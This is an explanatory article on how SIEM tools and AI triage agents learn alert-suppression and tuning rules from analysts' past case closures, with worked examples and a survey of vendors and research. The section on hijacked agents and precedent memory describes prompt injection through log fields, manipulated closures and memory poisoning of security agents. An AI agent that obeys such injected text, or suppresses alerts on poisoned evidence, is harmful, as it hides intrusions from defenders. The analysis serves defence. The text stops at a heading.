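# Suppression and tuning rules that security agents derive from past case closures

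## Case closures and the rules derived from them

A suppression or tuning rule stops a security monitoring system from raising or showing a certain kind of alert. These systems raise more alerts than people can read, so security teams write such rules by hand. Increasingly, monitoring products and AI agents draft them too. The software reviews how analysts closed earlier alerts, finds a kind they repeatedly judged harmless, and proposes or applies a rule that silences similar alerts.

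Suppressing alerts shortens the team's queue but risks hiding an attack, which would do far more harm than a longer queue. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) observe in *REFINE*, a study of automated alert handling, that a harmless alert nobody closes merely stays in the queue, whereas missing a real one may leave an intrusion running. If past closures were wrong, through haste or because an attacker brought them about, a rule derived from them keeps hiding the same activity for as long as the rule is in force.

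### The life of one alert

In an invented example, a company has an account called svc-inventory that signs in to a few hundred servers on the first night of each month and lists the software on them. Each sign-in creates a log event that records the time, the account, the source machine and the destination machine. The company's security information and event management (SIEM) system collects these events and checks them against detection rules, which are queries or conditions that raise an alert when events match. One rule matches any account that signs in to more than 20 servers within ten minutes, because an intruder with a stolen password may move through a network that way. When the inventory job starts, its sign-ins match this rule and the SIEM raises an alert.

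Other systems also send alerts to the same queue. One is XDR (extended detection and response), which combines detections from endpoints (such as laptops and servers), identities, email and cloud services. Each alert lists its entities, which are the users, hosts, addresses, files or processes involved. In this example, they are the account svc-inventory and the server INV-01, where the job runs. The system then opens a case, which many products call an incident and which may hold several related alerts.

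An analyst in the company's security operations centre (SOC), the team that works through the queue, now investigates the alert. The investigator may instead be a triage agent, an AI agent that investigates alerts and recommends or records a disposition (the verdict on the case). Either needs to know who owns the account, whether a job was due at that hour, and whether INV-01 is the usual machine. If the answers fit expected activity, the investigator closes the case. "Closure" means both this act and the record it leaves, which includes the disposition, any comment, and the name of the person or software that closed the case.

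### What a disposition records

In Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, analysts must choose one of five reasons when closing a case: true positive (suspicious activity), benign positive (suspicious but expected), false positive through incorrect alert logic, false positive through incorrect data, or undetermined. When Microsoft made the choice mandatory, it said customers could then measure the quality of their alerts and tune out false positives. Some vendors also use the verdicts as feedback for the product. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Resolution reasons for incidents and alerts* (2024), closures as true positive or false positive help its monitoring platform identify real threats. If an analyst picks a reason only to get past a mandatory field, any system that learns from the verdicts will learn from that one too.

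In everyday speech, people call almost any harmless alert a false positive. Cloud Security Alliance's *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"* objects to this usage with an example from Active Directory, the Windows directory of users and machines. A detection that looks for someone listing all the accounts may fire when the directory's own servers synchronise. Responders will nearly always record the alert as a false positive, even though the detection found the activity it looks for. The accurate term is benign positive, which means an alert that correctly reports activity that was authorised or harmless.

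Expel, a company that monitors other firms' systems, makes the same distinction under slightly different names in its list of closing reasons, *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*. Its analysts choose "benign" when a signature fired on the activity it was looking for but the context shows no threat. They choose "false positive" when the signature's logic did not match its intent, for example when it flags a login as foreign but the address is in Kentucky.

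The distinction between false and benign positives determines the remedy. A false positive means that the rule or its data is wrong, and an engineer can repair it for everyone. In the Kentucky case, the repair is a better table of locations, because a rule that ignored that one address would leave the fault in place for the next. A benign positive involves no fault in the detection. The activity was harmless because of facts outside the event, such as who was at the keyboard, whether they had permission, and whether the work was due that night. Microsoft's support pages give the example of someone who raises their own access rights to deploy a legitimate change. Most teams want to hear about every such elevation, since the next one may be unapproved, so the best response could well be no rule. Other benign positives need only a narrow, temporary rule. Microsoft mentions maintenance work that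 sets off harmless alerts during its planned hours, while the same alerts at any other time would be true incidents.

Expel notes that most behavioural signatures, which detect kinds of activity rather than known bad files, end up in its "benign" category. If other teams see the same, a process that learns from closures will work largely with benign positives, for which suppression is the more dangerous remedy.

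Labels also vary too much between products for software to rely on them without checking their definitions. WithSecure's *Closed Resolutions for Broad Context Detections* lists "Accepted Behavior" for intentional and authorised activity, but uses "False Positive" both when the detection was wrong and when the same alert keeps appearing without security relevance. Other closures, such as Expel's "inconclusive", mean that the investigator lacked the evidence to decide. A tuning process that sorts closures into "true positive" and "everything else" would count these as evidence that the activity was harmless.

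### Exclusion, suppression and threshold change

A learned rule is an exclusion, a suppression or a threshold change that a person or a program derived from past closures.

An exclusion stops a detection rule from matching certain events. Elastic's *Security exceptions* calls this an "exception" and says it prevents an alert even when the rule's other criteria are met. For the inventory job, an exclusion could make the sign-in rule skip events where the account is svc-inventory and the source is INV-01.

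A suppression rule hides or resolves an alert without changing the detection that raised it. In Microsoft's endpoint product, an analyst can build one from a file's hash, name or folder, an IP address, a URL or a command line. When an alert meets all the chosen conditions, the product automatically resolves it or hides it from the portal. A company might use such a rule for alerts about its own software installer. Vendors define the term differently. In Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives*, "suppression" means showing the first alert and keeping its duplicates out of the queue for a set time.

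A threshold change alters the count, score or rate at which a detection rule raises an alert. The invented company could raise its limit from 20 servers to 500 so that the inventory job no longer sets off the rule. However, an intruder who reached 300 servers from another account wouldn't set it off either, because the new limit would apply to every account.

In Sentinel, an analyst can easily create an automation rule from a single harmless case. A side panel offers conditions drawn from the entities in that case, along with a closing reason for future cases that the rule closes. The rule expires after 24 hours by default, which Microsoft notes lowers the chance of missing a real attack, but the analyst can set a later date. A tuning process derives rules in much the same way, using more cases and less manual input.

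### Learned rules, retraining and hijacked agents

Closures can change a monitoring system without any rule by serving as training data for a classifier, a statistical model that sorts alerts into categories such as benign and malicious. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights so that its output matches a set of labels as closely as possible, and past dispositions can supply those labels. AACT, which Turcotte and colleagues presented in 2025, is one such system. *CORTEX* (2025) describes it as imitating analysts' actions to close benign alerts automatically and escalate critical ones.

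A hijacked agent writes a rule because an attacker told it to. The attacker can place the instruction in material that the agent reads as evidence. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) showed that text an outsider places in log fields can sway a language model's verdict, though the study tested only one older model, which could not write rules.

A security agent can learn a harmful rule without receiving a hostile instruction or having its weights changed. The tuning process works as designed and draws a reasonable conclusion from false evidence. Defenders have to account for this difference in every part of their response.

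| | Learned rule | Retrained classifier | Rule from a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One exclusion, suppression or threshold | Many numerical weights | A rule, or anything else the agent can write |
| Who has the authority | The tuning process, within limits the security team sets, or a reviewer who approves each proposal | The team or vendor that trains the model | Nobody; the attacker borrows the agent's permissions |
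| Examples it takes | A handful of closures, sometimes one | From a few near-copies of one target to a large share of all labels | No closures; one instruction that the agent obeys |
| How readable the change is | A person can read the condition | Only tests reveal the effect | A person can read the condition, but the stated reason may be false |
| How to undo it | Delete the rule and correct the closures | Restore an earlier model, or correct the labels and retrain | Delete the rule, block the instruction's way in, and review the agent's other actions |
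| Which defence fits | Check the evidence, limit the scope, set an end date | Keep a set of trusted labels and test on specific attacks | Separate log text from instructions and restrict what the agent may write |

The number of examples for retraining is the entry that most needs evidence, since published results differ by orders of magnitude. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort malware into seven families and flipped a growing share of the training labels at random. A support vector machine, an older method that separates classes by a boundary, kept almost all its accuracy until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost accuracy steadily from the start. These results are reassuring about careless analysts but provide little evidence about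 attackers, because the flips were random and only changed one malware family to another, never to "benign".

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that relabelled attacks as benign in an intrusion classifier's training data. With 56 or 113 of the 1,134 attack labels flipped, the classifier still caught every attack in the test set. With 170 flipped, or 15%, it missed 38.7% of them. Detection dropped without a gradual decline that might have warned an operator. False alarms also fell as the model became more likely to label traffic benign, so a team that tracked only its false-alarm rate would have seen an improvement. The classifier was a small quantum model whose accuracy varied widely between training runs even on clean data, so the exact tipping point is unlikely to hold for an ordinary alert classifier.

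Far fewer wrong labels are enough to do damage when they all concern the same thing. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight malware detectors with mislabelled near-copies of chosen files. With five copies per file in the training set, the detectors passed on average about 54% of the 30 targeted malware files as benign. With 100 copies per file, the share rose to about 97 or 98%, depending on the source of the labels. The detectors' average F1 score, a combined measure of missed malware and false alarms on ordinary files, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. These results assume that the defender collects the copies, but they suggest that a few bad labels can matter even in a large training set, and that overall accuracy may not reveal the damage.

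A learned rule can need even fewer examples. WithSecure's system automatically applies the closing reason "Auto False Positive" when a detection matches a previous false positive.

Readability is mostly an advantage of learned rules, but people can still misread their conditions. *Handling false positives in Azure Sentinel* (Shezaf, 2021) offers an exclusion meant to apply only when a particular address and a particular user appear in the same alert. However, the query keeps an event only if the address *and* the user differ from those specified, so it drops every event that has either one. To drop only events that have both, it would need to keep an event if the address *or* the user differs. Microsoft's documentation includes the same line with the same explanation. If a vendor's own example can hide more events than described, a reviewer who glances at a machine-written condition can make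 the same mistake.

### The same three wrong closures in each case

Suppose the inventory job has run for nine months and analysts have correctly closed nine alerts as benign positives, all from INV-01. An intruder then obtains the account's password and, on three nights, uses it from an ordinary workstation, WS-212, to reach a series of file servers. Each time, the sign-in rule raises an alert, and the analyst on duty recognises the account name, writes "inventory run" in the comment field and closes the case as a benign positive.

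The tuning process now finds twelve benign positives for one detection rule and one account. Nine of them would have supported an exclusion for svc-inventory on INV-01. The source machine varies once the three new closures are included, so a process that keeps only the common features drops the machine from the condition and proposes to exclude the account altogether. A back test, which runs a proposed rule over stored events to see which past alerts it would have removed, finds the same twelve alerts, all closed as benign. Someone approves the rule, and the intruder can then use the account from any machine on any night without triggering this detection. This creates a blind spot, which is malicious activity that would have raised an alert but no longer does because of a rule.

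Suppose the company instead retrains a classifier on 10,000 past closures. The three wrong ones make up 0.03% of the labels. The results for the intrusion classifier above suggest that this is far too few to matter, but those of Yang and colleagues suggest that a few near-identical examples might change the verdict on just this activity. The team can't tell from the model's weights, so it has to run the model on a sign-in spree from WS-212 and check the score. Any effect may also extend to similar-looking alerts about other accounts, whereas an exclusion for svc-inventory applies only to that account.

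The three closures contain no instructions, so they cannot give an attacker control of an agent, and an attacker who already has control does not need them. An agent that resisted every injected instruction would still learn the wrong lesson from the comment "inventory run". However, injected text can also lead to a bad rule indirectly. If text in a log misleads a triage agent into a benign verdict, it creates a manipulated closure, one whose benign disposition an attacker caused by deceiving or impersonating whoever recorded it. A tuning process that no attacker has compromised may later turn that closure into a rule.

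Recovery also differs. Once the company discovers the intruder, an engineer can delete the exclusion in a minute and the alerts return. But all twelve closures remain in the record, and the process may propose the same exclusion at its next run unless someone corrects the three wrong ones. With the retrained classifier, the company has to restore an earlier model or train again. After a hijacking, deleting the rule is only a small part of recovery, because the agent may have written, closed or changed other things while it followed the attacker's instructions.

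### Old cases read at each triage

Some systems show past cases to whoever decides the next one, without changing the rules or the weights. Godgart, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *New Ruxie AI power-up*, describe such a "precedent engine" at Expel. The software converts the text of a new alert into a vector, a list of numbers that places alerts with similar content near one another, and finds the nearest closed alerts. It then shows a suggested classification (benign, malicious or unknown), the matching cases, and what would change the suggestion. One sample explanation reads "9 of 10 nearest neighbors were benign".

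When a system of this kind assesses the intruder's next sign-in, its ten closest matches are the three wrong closures from WS-212, followed by seven of the nine correct closures from INV-01. All ten were closed as benign. No exclusion exists and the alert still appears in the queue, but the verdict is likely to be benign, the same outcome a suppression would have produced. If so, the record will hold a thirteenth benign case that the system can match against the following night.

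Expel has safeguards against this. A weak match, or one drawn from unverified history, defaults to escalation. A gate prevents known true-positive patterns from being classified as benign, and the analyst always makes the final disposition. Expel says the engine would suppress fewer than 1% of true positives, but that figure can only count attacks that somebody recognised as attacks, so it would not include the three alerts from WS-212. Expel also passes the engine's output to a triage agent that can escalate or de-escalate alerts, so the history can influence a case before an analyst reviews it.

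Other agents, such as the one in REFINE, read a digest of old cases. This digest is a written "skill" containing principles, a triage strategy, lessons and edge cases. A language model distils it from analysts' dispositions and revises it over many rounds. Chen and colleagues accept a skill only if it escalates every threat in a set of 100 past alerts. On later alerts from the same SOC, the agent escalated every threat in three of four scenarios and about 81% in the fourth. The acceptance condition protects against a skill that grows too permissive, but it counts as threats only the alerts that analysts judged to be threats. In the credential-theft scenario, the 100 alerts included eight threats. If analysts had wrongly dismissed three of them, the condition would have required a skill to escalate only the other five, and a skill that also escalated the three would have scored lower on accuracy.

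Condensing cases into lessons adds the risk of losing a qualification. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the way agents form memories, has an example from server operations. Sound experiences lead to a policy of restarting a failing service if the new release is confirmed to be isolated from live customers, and rolling the release back otherwise. The poisoned version is to restart whenever the health check fails. In the invented company, the equivalent would be shortening "close inventory sign-ins from INV-01 on the scheduled night" to "close inventory sign-ins".

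Whether to treat such a memory as a rule is partly a matter of judgement. The agent still decides each alert afresh, so an unusual source machine or hour can change the verdict, and correcting a closure changes the precedents for the very next alert. But a store of precedents contains no condition that someone could approve, limit or expire, and past cases can strongly influence the verdict. *MemoryGraft* (2025), a study of attacks on stored experience, describes agents that assume retrieved memories are trustworthy and imitate the procedures in them. An auditor can measure this influence by giving the agent the same alert with and without the old cases. If the agent escalates the alert without them but closes it with them, the history is acting as a suppression rule and deserves the same scrutiny as one.

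## Methods for turning past closures into a proposed rule

To write an explicit rule, an agent collects the closures from a set period and groups them by the detection rule that raised the alert. Within each group, it looks for values, such as an account name or a program, that are common among the benign closures and rare among the malicious ones. It then generalises those values into a condition that a SIEM can evaluate, scores the condition against the closures, and writes the result as an exclusion, a suppression or a threshold change.

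The *Detection Rule Validation & Tuning Runbook*, a set of instructions for an AI agent with access to a SIEM and its case records, follows a similar process for one detection rule at a time. By default, the agent reads 90 days of alerts and gathers their dispositions. It samples the false positives and looks for what they share, such as an application, user group or part of the network. It also examines some true positives to confirm that the rule caught real attacks. The agent may then propose an exception, a new threshold, an extra condition or a split into several narrower rules, and engineers implement and test the change.

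The runbook relies on the agent's judgement to find patterns. A program can instead count every value in every closure, and the arithmetic is easy to do by hand for a small group of closures.

### An exclusion from ten closures

Suppose the invented company also has a detection rule that raises an alert when someone runs an encoded command in PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. Intruders encode commands to disguise them, but some management software also encodes commands routinely. Over 90 days, analysts closed ten of these alerts.

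| Closure | Account | Program that started PowerShell | Machine | Disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | svc-deploy | agent.exe | LAPTOP-014 | Benign positive |
| 2 | svc-deploy | agent.exe | LAPTOP-052 | Benign positive |
| 3 | svc-deploy | agent.exe | SERVER-03 | Benign positive |
| 4 | svc-deploy | agent.exe | LAPTOP-077 | Benign positive |
| 5 | svc-deploy | agent.exe | SERVER-08 | Benign positive |
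| 6 | svc-deploy | agent.exe | LAPTOP-101 | Benign positive |
| 7 | m.ortiz | cmd.exe | SERVER-03 | Benign positive |
| 8 | j.lee | winword.exe | LAPTOP-052 | True positive |
| 9 | svc-deploy | cmd.exe | SERVER-11 | True positive |
| 10 | k.tan | winword.exe | LAPTOP-090 | Undetermined |

The process sets the undetermined closure aside, which leaves seven benign closures and two malicious ones.

The six alerts from the deployment software came from six different machines, so no single machine name can cover them. The process can generalise the names to "laptop" or "server", or drop the machine from the condition. It then counts the closures that each candidate condition matches. A simple score for each candidate is B − 50M, where B is the number of benign closures matched and M is the number of malicious ones. The weight of 50 means that the company considers missing one real alert as bad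 as reading 50 harmless ones. Someone has to choose this weight, because it can't be calculated from the closures.

| Candidate condition | Benign matched (of 7) | Malicious matched (of 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account is svc-deploy | 6 | 1 | −44 |
| Program is agent.exe | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Program is cmd.exe | 1 | 1 | −49 |
| Machine is a laptop | 4 | 1 | −46 |
| Account is svc-deploy and program is agent.exe | 6 | 0 | 6 |

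A condition on the account alone would hide the attack in closure 9, where an intruder used svc-deploy from a command prompt. A condition on the program agent.exe matches the same six benign closures and neither attack. Adding the account to it leaves these counts unchanged, so both versions score the same. Requiring both is safer, because a condition on the program alone would also silence alerts for any other account that runs a file called agent.exe, and nobody has ever judged such an alert. The proposed change therefore makes the detection rule skip events where the account is svc-deploy and the program is agent.exe, which would have removed six of the ten alerts.

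The zero in the malicious column is weak evidence because there are only two true positives. Even if half of all attacks that trigger this detection matched the condition, there would be a one in four chance that neither true positive did. The result also depends on the verdict for case 9. If the analyst had wrongly closed it as benign, the account alone would have gone from six benign matches and one malicious match to seven benign and none malicious. It would then have scored 7 against 6 for the narrower condition, and the process would have proposed excluding the account everywhere.

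### A threshold from eleven closures

Changing a threshold requires the same comparison, made along a numeric scale. Suppose another detection rule raises an alert when an account has at least ten failed sign-ins within ten minutes. Analysts closed eight of its alerts as benign and three as true positives. The benign alerts had 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 31 failures, and the true positives had 22, 40 and 95.

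The process tries each possible limit and counts the alerts it would remove. Any limit from 19 to 22 removes seven of the eight benign alerts and keeps all three attacks. A limit of 23 loses the attack with 22 failures. A limit of 32 also removes the last benign alert, but still loses that attack. With a weight of 50 on each lost attack, every limit from 19 to 22 scores 7, and 19 is the cautious choice because no alert with 19, 20 or 21 failures was closed as benign. If the benign alert with 31 failures came from a scanner with an expired password, the company should fix the scanner rather than raise the limit.

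Past closures can support raising a rule's alert threshold but not lowering it. If a rule alerts at ten attempts, an attacker who stops at nine raises no alert, so there is no closure to learn from. Evidence for a lower threshold has to come from stored events. The *Detection Rule Validation & Tuning Runbook* has a separate step in which the agent searches those events for variants of the attack that the rule missed.

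### Rules from alert frequency

Some generators ignore dispositions and use only alert frequency. In the PowerShell example, the most frequent value is the account svc-deploy, which appears in seven of the ten alerts, while agent.exe appears in six. These generators would base the rule on the account and hide the attack.

The Falco Rule Tuner, from the cloud security company Sysdig, is a commercial feature of this general type. Falco is an open-source tool that checks activity in containers (isolated packages of software) and cloud services against rules. *Automated Falco rule tuning* (Lugo, 2021) describes how the tuner identifies noisy rules and adds recommended exceptions at least once a day, after which the security team keeps or deletes them. The announcement doesn't mention dispositions or any measure of noise. Somebody therefore judges whether the activity is harmless only when the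 team decides whether to keep an exception, after the program has picked the condition. Sysdig also changed the format of Falco rules so that exceptions have their own field instead of extra text at the end of the rule's condition. This makes them easier to generate, and presumably easier to list and review.

*Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms* (Julisch, 2003), an early study of frequent alerts, examined every alarm from 2001 from 16 intrusion detection systems at 11 large companies. These systems compared network traffic with known attack patterns, and some of them averaged several hundred thousand alarms a month. Julisch observed that a few persistent causes, such as a faulty router or an unusual website, produced most of the alarms. Alarms from one cause tend to resemble each other, so a program that groups similar alarms should help someone find the cause.

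The program starts with a hierarchy for each attribute of an alarm. An address, for example, belongs to the category "web server", which belongs to "server", which belongs to "machine". A date may belong to "workday". The program replaces specific values with broader ones until enough alarms share the same description to form a cluster of a minimum size, by default a tenth of the alarms being searched. It then removes that cluster and repeats the search on the rest. To avoid chance groupings, Julisch ran the program on two overlapping samples and kept only the clusters that appeared in both. On average, 18 descriptions covered 90% of a month's alarms at one site, and a person needed one or two hours to interpret them.

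In one example, a system raised 156,380 alarms in April 2001, and 13 clusters accounted for 95% of them. Two of the clusters, totaling more than 100,000 alarms, came from a search engine that replaced the dots in web addresses with "%2E", a code the system treated as an attack. Julisch turned the descriptions of all 13 clusters into filters and found that they would have discarded 82% of the alarms in May. However, one cluster described a machine that seemed to be using an unknown protocol as a covert channel, a hidden route for passing data. Used as a suppression rule, that filter would have concealed probable malicious activity.

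For a larger test, Julisch derived filters each month for four of the systems and applied them to the following month. The filters removed 70% of alarms on average. They removed about 95% on an internal network where most alarms came from management software. At a site outside a company's firewall, they removed almost none in two months, after a temporary network fault had raised 1.4 million alarms, because rules learned from one month are of little use when the next month's alarms have a different cause.

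The 70% is an estimate of how far alarms would fall if a team dealt with every cause, malicious or benign, so it does not measure how many harmless alarms the team could safely suppress. Julisch couldn't go back and repair faults from 2001, so he used filters to estimate the effect of dealing with each cause. He also applied the cluster descriptions as filters on all 16 systems without investigating the causes, and the average reduction was again 70%. Human judgement therefore made hardly any difference to the volume, but only human judgement could distinguish a search engine from a covert channel. Julisch argued that careful filtering carries a small risk of discarding real attacks, but he did not quantify that risk because he considered doing so a difficult research problem. He preferred to repair the cause where possible.

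Al-Mamory and Zhang's later paper, *Intrusion detection alarms reduction using root cause analysis and clustering*, also groups alarms to find causes that people can remove.

### Rules and labels from analysts' decisions

Supervised methods use dispositions from the start. Pietraszek's *Using Adaptive Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (2004) presents ALAC, a system that learns from the labels an analyst gives to alerts. In "recommender" mode, it passes every alert to the analyst with a suggested label. In "agent" mode, it also processes some alerts on its own. Pietraszek acknowledges that the approach assumes people review most alerts promptly.

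ALAC uses RIPPER, an established program that learns if-then rules from labelled examples. RIPPER builds a rule by adding one condition at a time, choosing each to separate the classes better. It then prunes conditions that don't help on examples it held back, removes the examples the rule covers, and starts on the next rule. The rules are readable, which is one reason Pietraszek chose this kind of learner. But RIPPER's preference for short rules can make them too broad. Given the ten PowerShell closures, it would probably stop at "program is agent.exe", because adding the account wouldn't separate the classes any better.

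RIPPER normally writes rules for the rarer class and gives everything else the more common label by default. Attacks are usually the rarer class among alerts, so RIPPER would label an unfamiliar alert as harmless. A process that produces suppressions should instead write rules for benign activity, so that any alert the rules do not cover stays visible.

Pietraszek's dissertation, *Alert Classification to Reduce False Positives in Intrusion Detection* (2006), reports that ALAC cut false positives by up to 60% in tests on real and synthetic data, with "acceptable misclassification rates". Whether a rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Pietraszek then let the classifier leave doubtful alerts unlabeled. Abstaining on 10% of alerts reduced its total misclassification cost by up to 87%. This suggests that a tuning process should be able to propose no rule.

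The dissertation also combines ALAC with the clustering method developed from Julisch's work. The combined system clusters alerts, processes some clusters automatically, and sends the remaining alerts to ALAC. The cluster stage alone removed 63% of alerts on average. Clustering also helps to find missed intrusions and correct analysts' earlier labels. If analysts closed 197 of 200 near-identical alerts as benign and three as attacks, someone should check which group was mislabeled.

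Some alerts can be told apart only by what happened just before them. A self-signed security certificate, for example, may come from a harmless development server or from one that delivers malware. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) therefore groups events by what preceded them on the same machine. A neural network learns to predict each event from up to ten earlier events from the previous day, and weights each earlier event by how much it helps the prediction. Events of the same type with similar weighted histories then form a cluster. An operator examines a few events in each cluster and assigns a risk level, which the system also gives to later events that match. A cluster labelled harmless therefore works like a suppression rule, but it has no condition that a person can read.

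The data covered 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months. In the first month, the system sorted 94% of 2 million events into 1,642 clusters and left the rest for people to inspect. The researchers simulated the labelling with recorded risk levels, assuming an operator would check ten events in each cluster. They then applied the cluster labels to the following months. The system classified 87% of those later events automatically and reduced the total number to inspect by 90.5%. This figure assumes that people would otherwise have inspected every event. An existing triage system had already narrowed the 10.5 million to 2.7 million, so the reduction compared with normal practice was probably smaller.

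Van Ede and colleagues report that the system underestimated the risk of 47 out of about 6.1 million events (fewer than 0.001%), but most of the 6.1 million were informational and could not be underestimated. Of the 47, the system rated 35 as informational, which would have hidden them from analysts. One was the first detection of the Bladabindi backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access, on a machine with no earlier events. The researchers found that the system had flagged at least one other step of every attack it partly hid in this way. None of the roughly 12,900 events that operators had confirmed as attacks received a rating below "high". Most of the system's errors overestimated risk, and it rated about 504,000 informational events too high. Like Expel's figure for its precedent engine, these counts leave out attacks that nobody recognised.

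Checking only a sample of each cluster is another source of error. Of the 1,642 clusters in the study, 238 contained events with different risk levels, and these mixed clusters held about a third of all clustered events. The chance that a random sample of k events will include at least one malicious event is 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k), where N is the cluster's size, m is the number of malicious events, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a cluster of 100 events with two malicious ones, a sample of ten would include a malicious event only 19% of the time. Across the study's mixed clusters, ten samples gave about an 85% chance of noticing the mixture or at least finding the highest risk level, and reaching 95% took 95 samples.

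In the same study, the researchers compared DEEPCASE with throttling, a method that uses only frequency. Throttling shows the first alert of a kind and folds repeats into it for a set time. The researchers gave each group of repeats its most common risk level. With a 15-minute period, throttling halved the number of alerts and underestimated the risk of 0.79% of events. With a one-day period, it cut alerts by 88% and underestimated the risk of 1.34%. The automatic part of DEEPCASE had an error rate more than a thousand times lower at about the same reduction. However, DEEPCASE could pass difficult cases to a person, while throttling had to handle every event.

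DEEPCASE also needs fresh labels. Monthly updates raised its coverage of later events from 87% to 93%, mostly because operators had labelled new clusters. *BiCAM*, a later model, extends the approach by using the events after a given event as well as those before it.

### Conditions written by a language model

A language model can also use analysts' closing comments, which often contain facts that no structured field records. Suppose the comment on closure 6 in the PowerShell example reads "laptop rollout, finishes 30 June". Counting would not find that date, but a model could propose an exclusion, expiring on 30 June, for svc-deploy and agent.exe on laptops. If the comment on closure 7 says that m.ortiz was running a one-off script test, the model can leave that case out of any rule.

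The same ability lets a model write a condition that sounds right but does not fit the record. After reading "deployment account" in six comments, it may propose excluding svc-deploy altogether. Running the proposed condition over the closures and counting its matches, as with conditions that a program derives by counting, exposes the error. Here the count would show that the exclusion hides the attack in closure 9. Requiring the model to name the closures behind each part of its condition also lets a reviewer check whether the comments support it.

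*RuleGenie* (Shukla, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a related skill, recognising detection rules that duplicate each other. The system finds the five existing rules most similar to a given one, and a model then compares each pair and recommends keeping one, merging them or keeping both. It uses the text of the rules and doesn't read closures. On public collections of nearly 4,000 rules, GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, found more than 90% of the redundant pairs with a precision of about 65%, so roughly a third of the pairs it called redundant were not. Newer models may well do better, and writing an exclusion is a different task from comparing two rules. But a team that removed detections on this model's advice alone could have created blind spots, even though every recommendation came with a written argument.

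## Identifying the products and agents that learn rules from closures

Few companies program these methods themselves. They usually get them in products they already own, where the feature may be called "tuning insights", "customizations", "feedback" or "memory". An auditor therefore has to ask what each system that handles alerts reads, what it produces, who must approve the result, and what record remains.

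A search for these products and agents can start with what they produce or with what they can read. Their output can include exclusions inside detection queries, suppression and automation rules, changed thresholds or severities, and any text that an agent keeps as an instruction or lesson. A rule deserves a closer look if a service account created it or if its stated reason cites old cases. Checking which accounts and access tokens can read case records may also reveal a forgotten agent, even one that has not yet produced a rule.

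Some of the suppressions on such a list will not come from past closures. Microsoft supplies built-in tuning rules for Defender, its XDR product, and turned on a new set for endpoints by default on 18 February 2026. Some of these rules resolve alerts, and others reclassify them as "behaviors", which don't appear in the queue or open an incident. Administrators can see and disable all of them in the alert tuning settings. They hide alerts just as learned rules do, but they come from Microsoft, so correcting a customer's closures would not change them.

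If a vendor's documentation doesn't make clear whether a product learns from closures, the auditor can close several harmless test alerts with the same unusual phrase in the comments, then look for that phrase, or for the test account's name, in proposed rules, agent instructions and later case summaries. Finding either one proves that something reads the closures, but a failed search is weak evidence because the system may need more cases or more time. The auditor should mark the test cases afterwards so that no tuning process counts them.

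### Recommendations from labelled cases

Sentinel's "tuning insights" identify entities that false positives have in common. A lightbulb icon marks each detection rule that has a recommendation. When an engineer opens the rule, one pane shows the number of open and closed incidents, another lists entities to exclude, and a third shows the four entities that appear most often in the rule's alerts. Microsoft says the entities in the exclusion list correlate highly with incidents the customer closed as false positives. The engineer can click a plus sign next to an entity to exclude it from future runs of the rule's query.

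*Detection tuning* (romarsia, 2021), a post on Microsoft's Sentinel blog, follows one tuning recommendation from start to finish. The detection rule looks for port scanning, in which a machine tries many network ports to find running services. It searches Palo Alto firewall logs for internal addresses that set off ten or more abnormal connection resets. Over 14 days, the rule produced seven incidents, and analysts closed five as true positives and two as false positives. The false positives occurred because the organisation used the address 122.168.0.1 for its own port scanning. Sentinel, which generated new recommendations every hour, recommended excluding that address. When the engineer accepted, Sentinel added a line to the rule's query, and the false-positive events disappeared from the preview graph.

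Two closures were enough to produce an exclusion in a rule that had been right five times out of seven. romarsia does not report whether the address also appeared in any of the five true positives. The post calls this case straightforward but recommends testing and examining such proposals in general. The main risk is that an intruder who takes over the scanning machine can now scan from it without setting off this rule, and a test over the same 14 days would not reveal that risk.

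The example also mislabels the incidents as false positives. The rule correctly detected port scanning that the organisation had authorised, so under Sentinel's own list of closing reasons they would be benign positives. Microsoft describes the recommendations only in terms of false positives. If the feature follows that description literally, it will make no recommendations for a team that labels its scanner's incidents correctly, or for the invented company, whose analysts closed every inventory alert as a benign positive. An auditor should check which label the analysts use for authorised activity before concluding that the feature is inactive.

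Reviewers can click through to the query behind the counts and the frequent entities. The exclusion list comes from Microsoft's machine-learning models and has no such link, so reviewers have to look up the closed incidents separately. The frequent-entities pane covers all the rule's alerts, whatever their disposition. Microsoft suggests that engineers might move a dominant entity to its own rule or exclude it as noise, but frequency alone does not justify an exclusion.

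In April 2026, Microsoft still listed tuning insights in its documentation, as a preview feature. However, the documentation describes them only for analytics rules, and Microsoft now recommends writing new rules as "custom detections", a newer type that Sentinel shares with Defender. Microsoft also plans to retire Sentinel's Azure portal in March 2027 and already offers Sentinel in the Defender portal. A company therefore needs to check which type of rule it has and whether the lightbulb appears in the portal its engineers use.

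Sumo Logic's *Improve Rules with Insight Trainer* describes a similar feature that uses a longer history. Sumo Logic's SIEM groups detections into cases called "insights". Each week, the Trainer analyses the insights that the team closed over the past 60 days. It gives each detection rule a "tunability" score of up to 100 and lists the users, addresses and other entities that an engineer might exclude from the rule. It may also recommend a different severity for the rule. Lower severities generally lead to fewer insights, so changing the severity acts much like changing a threshold. Sumo Logic advises writing exclusions first, because a few entities can cause many of the unwanted cases.

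Sumo Logic's closing reasons include "No Action", which means that the detection was valid but containment measures had already dealt with the problem. The team can set the Trainer to minimise false positives alone or together with "No Action" cases. This setting needs particular care because the second option treats blocked attacks as noise. If a firewall stopped the same intruder every night, the resulting closures could support silencing the rule that detected the attempts.

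Sumo Logic warns that the Trainer needs a realistic mix of closing reasons and won't work correctly if, for example, a team closes everything as a false positive. The Trainer also provides new weekly recommendations only if the team makes suggested changes at least once every two weeks, which could encourage a team to make changes it would otherwise not have made.

### Rules from a single verdict

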